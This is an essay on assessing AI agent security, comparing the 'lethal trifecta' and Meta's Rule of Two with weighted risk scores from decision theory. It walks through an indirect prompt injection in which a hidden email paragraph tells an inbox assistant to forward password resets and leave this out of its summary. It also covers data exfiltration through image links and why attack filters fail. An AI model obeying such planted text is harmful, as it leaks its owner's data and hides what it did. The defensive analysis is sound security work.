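# When a dangerous combination of agent capabilities should override an averaged risk score

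## Agents, prompt injection and two kinds of decision rule

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and acts on the results, with some freedom to choose its own steps. Companies and private users connect agents to mailboxes, document stores and payment systems, and somebody has to judge beforehand whether this is safe enough. A common method is to score the agent on several criteria and combine the scores into one figure. Some security practitioners object that three properties together should settle the judgement, however well the agent scores on other criteria. These are access to private data, exposure to text written by strangers, and a channel for sending data out. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta. Whether it should override the combined score depends partly on how attacks on agents work, and partly on when a good value on one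 criterion may make up for a bad value on another, which is an older question from decision theory.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A tool is ordinary software that the model can trigger by writing a request in an agreed format, for instance to search a mailbox for a certain word. The program around the model runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next step. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer. The user states the goal, but the model picks the steps, partly based on what the tools have returned.

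For example, an inbox assistant might have separate tools for reading new mail, searching the whole mailbox and sending messages. Every morning its owner asks it to summarise the new mail and answer routine enquiries. The mailbox holds contracts, salary letters and password-reset links. Anyone who knows the owner's address can put text in front of the assistant by sending an email.

### Prompt injection

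Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads as data. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text where the agent will come across it, such as in an email, a web page or a calendar invitation, rather than typing it into the agent.

A stranger could attack the inbox assistant by sending an email that looks like a supplier's enquiry. The email also contains a paragraph in white type on a white background, which tells any assistant processing the message to search the mailbox for password resets, forward the results to a given address, and leave this out of the summary. When the owner next asks for the usual summary, the assistant calls its reading tool, and the hidden paragraph enters the model's input together with the owner's request. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it searches the mailbox and then sends the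 results to that address. The attack uses the tools as they were designed, with permissions the owner granted, so the attacker doesn't need to guess a password or exploit a bug in the mail software.

The weakness arises because a language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the output of the tools as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to treat the parts differently, but this training produces only a tendency. Nothing in the usual design stops a sentence in a tool's output from steering the model's next step just as an instruction would. Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers largely solved by passing commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets a customer's name as a command. A conventional language model has no such separate channel.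 The inbox assistant also has to act on some of what it reads to be useful. For example, a colleague's message asking to move a meeting to Thursday is both data and a request.

A model's separation of instructions from data is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it. *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on building the separation into a model's architecture, uses a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The experimenter inserts an unrelated instruction, called a probe, into either the instruction part or the data part and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out probes in the instruction part and ignores them in the data part. A high score is weaker evidence of separation than resistance to deliberate attack would be, because an attacker chooses wording that is likely to work, while the probes are only out of place.

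### Access and ability

The word "capability" causes some confusion here. Security engineers often use it to mean what an agent's owner allows it to reach, while AI developers usually mean what a model can do, such as write working attack code or carry out a long plan.

The inbox assistant has access to outgoing mail because its owner connected a sending tool, and the owner can withdraw that access in a minute. Its ability, such as whether it could write a convincing fraudulent letter, depends on the underlying model and changes only when someone retrains or replaces that model. Access and ability can vary independently. Forwarding mail takes little skill, so a modest model with all three tools could leak the entire mailbox, which even a highly able model could not do without tools.

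A combination rule applies when certain properties are present together. These properties, called its legs, concern what an agent can access, whereas the capability thresholds that trigger stated safeguards in AI developers' safety policies concern a model's ability. Greater ability could raise or lower the risk of injection, because an abler model may be better at recognising a planted instruction but also better at carrying one out. A list of the agent's permissions does not show which effect is larger.

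### What an assessment has to decide

After an assessment of the inbox assistant, its owner can deploy it as it stands, restrict it by removing a tool or a permission, supervise it by having a person approve certain actions, or refuse it altogether. In the study of decisions with multiple criteria, this is a sorting problem, in which each option is assigned to a category independently of the other options. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) has four categories that fit this case quite closely: implementation is not advised, advised only after significant modifications, advised only after slight modifications, or advised without reservation.

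Ranking flaws for repair is a different task. A security team with 400 known flaws and enough staff to repair twenty a week has to decide which to repair first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, helps with that decision, and AIVSS, from the security organisation OWASP, adds an uplift for agent features to a CVSS score. A flaw ranked a few places too low is repaired later than it should be. But a ranking doesn't show whether any item on it is acceptable. Bouyssou and Marchant (2005), in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM*, observe that the best of a set of alternatives may still be undesirable, and that it can then be more appropriate to compare each alternative with a fixed norm. Their examples are credit analysts rating applications and academic programmes enrolling students. By the same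 reasoning, the safest of five inbox assistants may still be too unsafe to be given access to a mailbox.

### When one score may make up for another

Under a compensatory rule, a good value on one criterion can make up for a bad value on another. The standard case is additive. The assessor converts the score xᵢ on each criterion i into a value uᵢ(xᵢ), adds up the values, and passes the agent if

u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ) > t,

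where t is the pass mark. A weighted average is the special case in which each uᵢ(xᵢ) is a weight multiplied by the score. What the agent loses on one criterion it can regain on another, as long as the other scale has room left, although the choice of weights can limit the exchange.

Under a non-compensatory rule, some values determine the outcome regardless of the others. The table shows a case where the two approaches give conflicting results. An assessor scores two inbox assistants from 0 to 10, with 10 the safest. The scores come from a worked example by Figueira and colleagues, but the labels, the pass mark and the minimum are hypothetical.

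| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's security record | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Logging of actions | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Training of users | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Protection against data leaving | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| Average with equal weights | 8.125 | 8.100 |
| Average, pass mark of 8 | pass | pass |
| Veto below 6 on data leaving | refuse | pass |

Both assistants pass on the average score, and A comes out slightly ahead because its three small advantages offset one large deficit. Under the veto, the assessor refuses A, and better logging cannot change the outcome.

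With both methods, a small change in one score can change the result. If B's score for training rises from 7.3 to 7.5, its average becomes 8.150 and B overtakes A. Figueira and colleagues consider that change too small to justify the reversal. Under the veto, an assistant that scores 5.9 for protection against leaks fails and one that scores 6.0 passes, so the assessor would need a reason for setting the threshold there.

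The mathematician Peter Fishburn gave a general definition for comparisons between pairs. In Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, P(x, y) stands for the set of criteria on which option x is better than option y, and P(y, x) for the set on which y is better. A preference structure is non-compensatory if these two sets alone determine which option wins. In symbols, whenever

(P(x, y), P(y, x)) = (P(z, w), P(w, z)),

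x is preferred to y exactly when z is preferred to w. The size of each advantage drops out. Assistant A is better on three criteria and worse on one, and under this definition the verdict would be the same if A's protection against leaks were 8.4 or zero. That is clearly not what a security assessor wants from a veto, which depends on how bad the low score is. The security use of the term is therefore looser than the formal one. Fishburn himself thought that non-compensatory structures were probably much less common than compensatory ones.

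### Four forms of non-compensatory rule

A conjunctive rule accepts an option only if it is satisfactory on every criterion. In *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers*, Jedidi and Kohli quote the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who in 1951 described behaviour in which "several attributes are required, each to a minimum degree". The usual example is pilot selection, where high intelligence does not make up for poor eyesight.

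In 1970 Hillel Einhorn approximated conjunctive judgement with a nonlinear function and found that it fitted certain decision data better than a linear model. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) gives the formula: the logarithm of the overall judgement is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the separate scores, which amounts to multiplying the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, A in the table comes to 7.93 and B to 8.09, so the order reverses without any explicit veto. The approximation is less strict than a cut-off, though, because very high scores can still offset a low one unless the low score is zero.

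Under a disjunctive rule, an option passes if it is satisfactory on at least one criterion. An employer who hires anybody with either a relevant degree or ten years of experience uses this kind of rule.

A lexicographic rule puts the criteria in order of importance and decides by the most important one on which the options differ. If protection against leaks comes first, B beats A, and the assessor never looks at the logging. Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009) point out in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* that a weighted sum can imitate such a rule if each weight is larger than all the later weights together. Fishburn proved that preferences must be lexicographic if they are non-compensatory in his sense, they form a consistent ranking with ties allowed, and every criterion has at least three levels that matter. Under those conditions, a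 full ranking of agents without trade-offs has to be lexicographic, but sorting agents into "pass" and "refuse" leaves a wider choice of rules.

A veto rule lets one sufficiently bad value block an option that would otherwise pass. In Bouyssou and Marchant's version, an option passes if it is satisfactory on a sufficiently important set of criteria and has no "repulsive" value on any criterion. Figueira and colleagues describe a veto for comparing two options. With a veto threshold of 3, the gap of 3.1 between A and B on the last criterion in the table is enough to reject the statement that A is at least as good as B.

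The combination rule for agents differs slightly from all of these because no single value triggers it. It applies only when an agent has every capability in the combination. This makes it a conjunctive test for raising the alarm but a disjunctive test for passing, since an agent passes if it lacks even one of the capabilities. The rule is therefore much more lenient than a conjunctive test for passing, which would refuse the inbox assistant for reading strangers' mail even if it had no means of sending anything. An assessor can add the rule to a scoring system by treating "all capabilities present" as one extra criterion with a veto.

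Fishburn noticed that his definition allows values that are good separately to become undesirable in combination. This can make preferences circular. Suppose the owner always prefers an assistant that reads strangers' mail to one that does not, and always prefers one that can send to one that cannot, but prefers an assistant with neither power to one with both. The owner then prefers both powers to one, one to neither, and neither to both. The circle disappears if the value of sending depends on whether the assistant reads strangers' mail, so that the owner wants the ability to send in an assistant that does not read it but not in one that does. A combination rule makes this dependence explicit, and the case for the rule rests on whether the dependence is real.

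According to Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, people using compensatory strategies confront the conflict between criteria and resolve it by compromise, while those using non-compensatory strategies avoid the computational and emotional difficulty of trade-offs. A fixed rule is therefore quick to apply, but it may also lead an assessor to avoid a trade-off that deserved attention.

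Einhorn expected people to favour conjunctive judgement where a false positive, or accepting something that turns out badly, has serious consequences. The evidence that Ogilvie reviews is mixed. The conjunctive model described graduating students' job choices better than the linear one, but the two did about equally well when university staff and graduate students assessed applicants. In Ogilvie's own experiments, participants rated 40 job applicants on six pieces of information, and the linear model generally fitted better. When the instructions stressed the consequences of errors, the conjunctive model fitted about as well in one experiment but not in the other. These studies describe how people judge and don't show which rule gives better decisions. For the inbox assistant, a false positive is approving an agent that then leaks the mailbox, and the opposite error is refusing one that would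 have done its work safely.

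## The case for an absolute rule: the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An absolute rule sometimes requires an assessor to reject an agent that would have worked safely. Its supporters accept this because they doubt that anyone can show in advance that an agent with all three properties will withstand an attack. Willison (2025) made this argument in June, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, for people who connect language models to tools they choose themselves. Meta published a related rule for developers that October.

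### Willison's argument

Access to private data is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools, so many useful agents have it. Exposure to untrusted content covers any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook because it doesn't require a tool for sending messages. Any tool that can request a web address can leak data by putting it in the address. If the agent loads an image from an attacker's website and adds a password to the end of the image's address, the password appears in the website's logs. A link that the agent shows to the user can leak data in the same way when the user clicks on it.

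Willison points out that models follow instructions in the content they read, whoever wrote them, and that their behaviour varies from one run to the next. A developer can make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, for instance by telling it not to, but can't be confident that this will work every time, because an attacker can phrase the instruction in endlessly many ways. Willison concludes that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three properties into handing over private data.

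By June 2025 Willison had seen such attacks on more than a dozen products. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by closing the outbound channel, which removes one leg of the trifecta. Users who assemble an agent themselves don't have that protection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages them to combine tools from different suppliers, and no supplier controls the whole combination. Sometimes a single tool provides all three legs, as GitHub's did. Willison advises these users to avoid combining the three legs at all.

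Companies also sell filters, or guardrails, that try to detect injected instructions and block them. Willison observes that the sellers typically advertise a detection rate of about 95%, and replies that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". A short calculation supports this. If each attempt independently has a probability q of succeeding, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

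1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.05, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after 14 emails and a 99% chance after 90. Even if a filter stops 99% of attempts, the attacker needs only 69 emails for a better than even chance, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks one message will probably block close copies of it. Plain repetition therefore works less well than the formula suggests. But attackers can also learn from each failure and change the wording. In one test, attackers who did this broke all 12 published defences, a result that Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, takes as support for designing around the problem. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects that attackers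 will have to refine their attacks, so a log of failed tool calls could reveal an attack in its early stages. Such a log helps less if the attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the same product.

A different objection is that engineers have always built safe structures from unreliable materials. *The Economist* argued in September 2025 that AI developers should follow the Victorian engineers, who overbuilt because they could not trust their iron. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, accepts the comparison for software built on language models in general but not for security. If 1% of attacks can get through, an attacker will look for that 1%, whereas the loads on a bridge are not chosen to exploit its flaws. Extra layers of defense make a successful attack harder to find, but they don't provide the same kind of safety margin as extra iron in a bridge.

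Neither Willison nor Meta discusses scoring systems, but their argument applies to them. The inbox assistant's logging, user training and supplier security record do not close the path from the stranger's email to the outgoing message. If the assessor's question is whether that path exists, high marks on those criteria should not offset it. The argument is weaker on how much a leak would matter, because a plain reading of the trifecta does not distinguish between a mailbox full of password-reset links and a list of someone's lunch orders. Both count as private data.

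### A precedent in browser security

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has had a similar rule since 2019. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a piece of code may have no more than two of these properties:

- untrustworthy inputs
- an unsafe implementation language
- high privilege

The Chrome security team generally doesn't approve a new feature that combines untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege. An input is untrustworthy if it comes from an unverified source or has a complicated format, and almost everything a browser loads from the internet qualifies. In an unsafe language, such as C or C++, a programming error can corrupt memory, which an attacker may be able to use to take control of the program. Privilege is relative, but a process that can do anything the user can do has a lot of it.

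Chromium's rule was aimed at memory corruption. As of March 2019, only about 5 of 130 public Chromium bugs with the highest severity rating did not obviously stem from it. A programmer can satisfy the rule by writing the component in a memory-safe language such as Rust, running it in a sandbox (a process with few permissions), or verifying cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted company. The programmer can also convert the input to a much simpler format inside a sandbox before passing it on.

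Even this rule has exceptions. The Chromium project trusts certain well-tested components to handle hostile input at high privilege, and it acknowledges that some older code, including the network process on Windows, breaks the rule. In a separate document on browser security, the project also admits that insisting on the rule is preventing developers from shipping features.

Both Willison and Meta cite the Chromium rule, although Willison came across it only in August 2025, after naming the trifecta. The analogy is close but imperfect. In Chromium's rule, the weakness that attackers exploit is the unsafe language, which a programmer can remove by rewriting the component without losing any of the browser's functions. An agent's corresponding weakness is the model's tendency to follow instructions in the data it reads. Developers can't remove that tendency by rewriting code, so Willison and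 Meta both take it as given in their rules for agents. The three remaining properties all make an agent useful, so removing one usually sacrifices more usefulness than switching a browser component to Rust.

Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* are similarly strict about models inside the browser. They require developers to assume that an attacker who controls any input to a model controls all of its output, and they forbid using a model to clean untrusted data. By that standard, the inbox assistant would still be exposed to untrusted content if a second model summarised strangers' emails for it, because the summary could carry the attacker's instruction.

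### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies until research allows developers to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Until then, an agent must have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. Meta describes the resulting reduction in severity as deterministic, meaning that it comes from what the agent can reach and doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack.

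If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not run on its own. It needs at least supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation". Of the four possible outcomes of an assessment, the Rule of Two therefore excludes deploying the agent as it stands, but still allows restriction, supervision or refusal.

The rule applies to each session as a whole because a session has a single context window, the text that the model takes as input at each step. Once a hostile web page has entered that text, it can influence every later step, even if the agent never visits the web again. Private data also stays in the context window, but the program around the model can switch off the agent's ability to communicate at any moment.

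This explains why the order of steps matters when an agent changes configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with access to the internet but not to internal systems ([A] and [C]). It then makes a one-way switch, giving up the ability to communicate before it gains access to the internal systems ([A] and [B]). A hostile page from the first phase may still steer the agent in the second, but the agent cannot send out what it finds. If the developer later restored communication without starting a new session, the agent would have all three properties at once. A new session removes the old text only if nothing carries it over. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security practitioner's notes on Meta's post, asks whether "changing state" includes the agent's own internal state. This matters for agents that keep notes between sessions, because an injected instruction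 could survive in the notes.

Meta gives four hypothetical agents. Email-Bot is almost the same as the inbox assistant, and Meta shows how to fix it by restricting any one of the three properties. The other three are:

- A travel assistant for the public reads the web and knows the user's private details, so Meta restricts [C]. A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent may open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself.
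- A research assistant fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary websites, so Meta restricts [B]. Its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts, and it receives little private information beyond the user's initial request.
- An internal coding agent changes production systems at a speed that makes constant human approval impractical, so Meta restricts [A]. A filter admits only data from suitable authors, and people review cases where the filter has wrongly blocked something.

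None of these examples removes a property completely. The travel assistant still makes bookings, and the research assistant still has whatever the user typed into the request. mbgsec approves of this approach, in which Meta narrows the inputs that the agent can pass to its tools, whereas Willison would block the third leg. Narrowing the inputs preserves more of the agent's usefulness, but somebody has to decide when a property is limited enough to count as absent. mbgsec is less convinced by the filter on authors, because programmers don't cryptographically sign most of their code changes. Chromium requires that kind of proof before it treats a source as trustworthy.

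Meta also says the rule is not sufficient protection against an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions, spam or false statements in the agent's answers. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for instance when a user clicks through a warning without reading it. Meta calls the rule a supplement to established principles such as least privilege, under which a program receives only the permissions it needs. It also expects some popular uses to fit the rule badly, such as a process that runs in the background with no person supervising it, and is researching whether other AI systems could do the supervising.

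### What each removal costs the inbox assistant

Removing any one of the three capabilities would keep the stranger's email from leaking the owner's password resets, but the owner would give up much more by removing some than others.

To remove untrusted content, the owner could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders. This would keep the stranger's email out of the model's input, but the assistant could no longer summarise messages from new customers or answer their enquiries, which is a large part of its job. Untrusted content could still get in if a trusted colleague forwarded a stranger's message or lost control of an account. The filter would also have to cover mailbox searches, since old messages from strangers are in the same mailbox as the salary letters. mbgsec says the big problem with Meta's example is that untrusted and private mail arrive in one place and are hard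 to tell apart.

Removing access to private data would mean withdrawing the search tool and keeping the assistant away from anything confidential. The hidden instruction could still reach the model, but an attacker would have little to steal. Meta's version of this option is a bot that runs in a test environment, which shows how strict the restriction has to be. Even reading only new mail gives the assistant access to private data, because new mail can include password-reset links. An assistant without access to private data could perhaps use a published price list to answer enquiries from a public form, but it couldn't manage anybody's inbox.

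The owner's remaining option is to close the outbound channel. The assistant could prepare drafts for the owner to approve, or send only to trusted recipients. It would still summarise everything and could draw on old correspondence when drafting. The owner would lose the automatic replies and have to spend time reading each draft properly. Closing the channel also takes some care. The summary must not load images from outside or display links with data in the address, and attackers have repeatedly found gaps in lists of approved websites.

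Willison considers the outbound leg generally the easiest to restrict, and he appears to be right for this assistant. When the coding tool Cursor advised its users to connect only to sources of trusted content, Willison replied that this was difficult because attackers have so many ways to insert text. An agent such as Meta's internal coding agent exists to act, so closing the outbound leg would defeat its purpose, and filtering its inputs may be more practical.

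### Where the two rules disagree

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Let U stand for exposure to untrusted content, P for access to private data, and X for the ability to communicate externally. Let S stand for access to a sensitive system and W for the ability to change state. Willison's combination is

U and P and X,

while Meta's is

U and (P or S) and (X or W).

Any session that meets Willison's condition also meets Meta's, but the reverse is not true. The only other difference is in what the assessor counts, since Willison writes about the tools an agent combines and Meta writes about what the agent can do within one session. The following agents are hypothetical, and the verdicts come from applying each rule's wording.

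| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox assistant that can read and delete mail but not send anything out | Not flagged | Flagged | Deleting mail changes state |
| Reception assistant that reads visitors' messages and unlocks doors, with no access to private data | Not flagged | Flagged | The locks are a sensitive system |
| Coding agent that reads public bug reports and edits a company's private code, with no outbound channel | Not flagged | Flagged | Editing code changes state |
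| Research agent that browses the web, then loses all ability to communicate or change state before it opens company files | Flagged, if the assessor goes by the list of tools | Not flagged | The session never has all three properties at once |

In the first three cases Meta's verdict looks better. A stranger could email the inbox assistant an instruction to delete every invoice from a competitor, and the owner would lose the invoices even though no data left the mailbox. Willison wrote that prompt injection can cause even nastier harm than data theft, that the trifecta doesn't cover such harm, and that Meta's addition of changing state neatly solves the problem.

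The research agent is harder to judge. Meta's verdict holds only if the switch is one-way and the program around the model enforces it. An assessor who has only a list of tools can't check either condition. Counting tools is therefore safer when the assessor knows nothing else, but it penalises a developer who has separated the phases.

Writers have also begun to use the older name for the wider version. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying autonomous agents, describes the lethal trifecta as including the ability to "communicate with or act upon external services", and lists installing software and modifying system settings as possible results. An assessor who reads that an agent "has the trifecta" should check which definition the writer used.

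### The dispute over safe pairs

Meta's original diagram showed three overlapping circles, labelled "danger" in the centre and "safe" where only two circles overlapped. Willison welcomed the rule but soon added an objection to his post. One of the "safe" pairs is not safe, because an agent that reads untrustworthy inputs and can change state may do harm even without access to private data or private systems. He also saw that making an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

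Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property [B] includes access to any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without [B] can write to and communicate with other systems, but none that matter for its user's security. Ayzenberg's example was an agent in a tight sandbox or cut off from production systems. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

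The reply answers the objection but makes the rule somewhat less simple. If [B] covers everything an attacker could seriously damage, an agent without [B] can't do serious damage, more or less by definition. The hard part is then deciding what is sensitive. Suppose the inbox assistant has lost its access to the mailbox but can still send from the owner's address. A stranger could use it to send fraudulent messages to the owner's customers. On Ayzenberg's reading, the sending account is a sensitive system, so the assistant still has all three properties and needs supervision. An assessor who took [B] to mean only stored data would have approved it.

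The other pairs carry some risk too. An assistant with [A] and [B] can't send anything, but a planted instruction could make it tell the owner that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the owner might then pay the attacker. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes of prompt injection, which seems too mild for this case. An agent with [B] and [C] but no untrustworthy inputs can still delete a database by mistake. The rule is meant to prevent prompt injection, so this isn't a defect in it, but passing the rule shouldn't count as general approval. The rule is a stronger reason to stop an agent with all three properties than to approve one with two.

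### Adoption by vendors and official bodies

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, is close to what Willison recommends. It limits outbound network requests so that an injected instruction can't easily send data to an attacker. Such instructions can still appear in the material ChatGPT reads and distort its answers. Willison approved of the mode because its limits are deterministic and no AI system decides whether to apply them. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, presented it as a tool for people at elevated risk, who would accept losing some functions for the added protection. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

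The data company Databricks adopted Meta's rule in its security guidance but softened it. It agrees that removing one of the three properties entirely is the most effective defence. But it finds that most agents need some degree of all three, so it recommends hardening each one instead. Its example agent reads social media posts, combines them with customer records and writes the results to company tables. Databricks limits the agent to data its user is allowed to see, filters the incoming text, and blocks outbound connections except to approved destinations. These measures are sensible, but an agent that keeps all three properties and runs unsupervised doesn't satisfy the Rule of Two. Databricks's version is closer to a checklist than a veto, because it lets several partial protections together make up for not removing a property entirely.

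The security company Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* uses Willison's term and advises practitioners to assume that an attacker will take over the model and to focus on limiting the damage. Google's Chrome team also chose layered defences over a rule that counts capabilities for its browsing agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design that sorts websites into those the agent may only read and those on which it may also click and type. A separate model, shielded from web content, checks each proposed action, and the agent asks the user before purchases, payments or messages. An agent that shops on a logged-in account has all three of Meta's properties, but the confirmations bring it closer to Meta's exception for supervised agents.

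One official body, the NCSC, has published a principle stricter in one respect than either rule. David C recommends that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The idea comes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. A stranger has no right to search the owner's mailbox, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should have no right to search it either, even if it can't send anything out. Both the trifecta and the Rule of Two would allow that search. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the idea's author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

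In May 2026 the NCSC and agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with the Australian centre, ASD's ACSC, as first author. It advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, which may carry less risk. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access to sensitive data. That advice mostly concerns the private-data part of the trifecta, and it applies whether or not the other two parts are present.

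Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default in most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode replaces most requests for human approval with automatic checks. The change followed a commissioned test in which no injection succeeded. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and said he would put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

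## The case for weighted scores

An absolute rule does little to help a company with hundreds of agents decide which to examine first. Suppose a company has 300 agents, 120 of them have the lethal trifecta, and its security staff can review five a week. The rule flags all 120 without ranking them, and reviewing them will take 24 weeks. The order matters a great deal, because one of the agents might handle lunch orders and another the payroll.

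The rule also ignores differences among the agents that pass. Three yes-or-no properties give eight possible profiles, and the trifecta test puts seven of them in the same group. An agent with two of the properties may be one new tool away from having all three, but it passes just like an agent with none. Any cutoff loses information this way. A veto on scores below 6, for example, treats scores of 6 and 10 alike.

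Scores can also reflect partial improvements. If the owner of the inbox assistant limits it to a list of approved recipients, a leak becomes less likely even if the list has gaps. Under a combination rule, this limit doesn't change the result until somebody decides that the outbound channel is closed, at which point the override no longer applies.

### Simple formulas and expert judgement

The best-known evidence for simple scores comes from psychology. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared people's predictions with those of linear models, which are weighted sums. A "proper" model uses the weights that best fit known outcomes, while an "improper" one uses weights chosen in some other way, such as equal or random weights.

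The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes in five studies, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For the random weights, the researchers chose only whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction.

| Prediction task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients had neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
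| Illinois students' grades, with Illinois students as judges | .33 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| The same grades, with Oregon students as judges | .37 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison, and random weights did at least as well as the judges. In the first study, 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 patients from their test profiles. The comparison with the Oregon admissions committee is weaker because it covers only 23 students.

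Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing and coding the relevant information but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had practically no correlation with survival time, but a statistical model that combined the doctors' own codes did predict it. A security assessor may likewise know which features of an agent matter and still misjudge its overall risk.

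Equal weights are also useful when there is little data on outcomes. According to Dawes, fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 observations per variable before they predict new cases better than equal weights. For a formula with ten variables, that means 150 to 200 agents with known outcomes, which few companies are likely to have. Equal weights can also settle disagreements. When officials in Denver could not agree on how to weigh the effects of police ammunition, two researchers gave equal weight to stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. They found a bullet that was better on all three than the one in use, and all the parties accepted it.

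This is good evidence against relying on an assessor's general impression. It is weaker evidence against a combination rule, because that is also a fixed formula. In one of Dawes's examples, a single test was more accurate than expert judgment. Loan officers predicting which of 60 firms would go bankrupt were right 74% of the time on average, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time.

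It's also unclear how well the result carries over to properties that are dangerous only together. Dawes says linear models work well when each variable has a "conditionally monotone" relationship with the outcome, meaning that increasing the variable shifts the expected outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the other variables. A sending tool roughly meets this condition, because it raises the risk of a leak in some agents and doesn't lower it in any. A simple sum can also work well when variables interact. In the ellipse experiment, the true value was a sum of products, ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, eccentricity and greyness, yet an equally weighted sum of the three variables had a correlation of .97 with it.

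Weighted scores are harder to defend when the danger requires three yes-or-no properties together. If all eight profiles are equally common, the number of properties an agent has correlates at only .65 with whether it has all three. The count still ranks the agent with all three highest, so it works better as a ranking than as a measure of risk. But if the score also includes logging and user training, the three properties must be weighted far more heavily than those factors to keep that agent on top.

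Critics objected that correlations don't reflect how much harm different errors do. Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparative, as when a university with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants. His reply fits the queue of 120 agents well, but not the decision whether to deploy any one of them.

### How well scores have predicted attacks on software

CVSS is the most familiar scoring system in software security. For each flaw, an assessor answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, what privileges the attack requires, and how badly the attack would affect the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A published method converts the answers into a score, which doesn't estimate the probability of an attack.

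The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates that probability directly. FIRST, the organisation behind CVSS, publishes a daily figure between 0 and 1 for the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the inputs include the flaw's age, its vendor, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and any public exploit code. EPSS leaves out how much damage an attack would do and what protections a particular company has.

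EPSS's developers compare repair strategies on three measures. Effort is the share of all flaws a strategy selects for repair, coverage is the share of exploited flaws it selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* (March 2025), repairing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more takes 50.7% effort and achieves 74.6% coverage at about 6% efficiency. EPSS reached roughly the same coverage with 6% effort and 47% efficiency.

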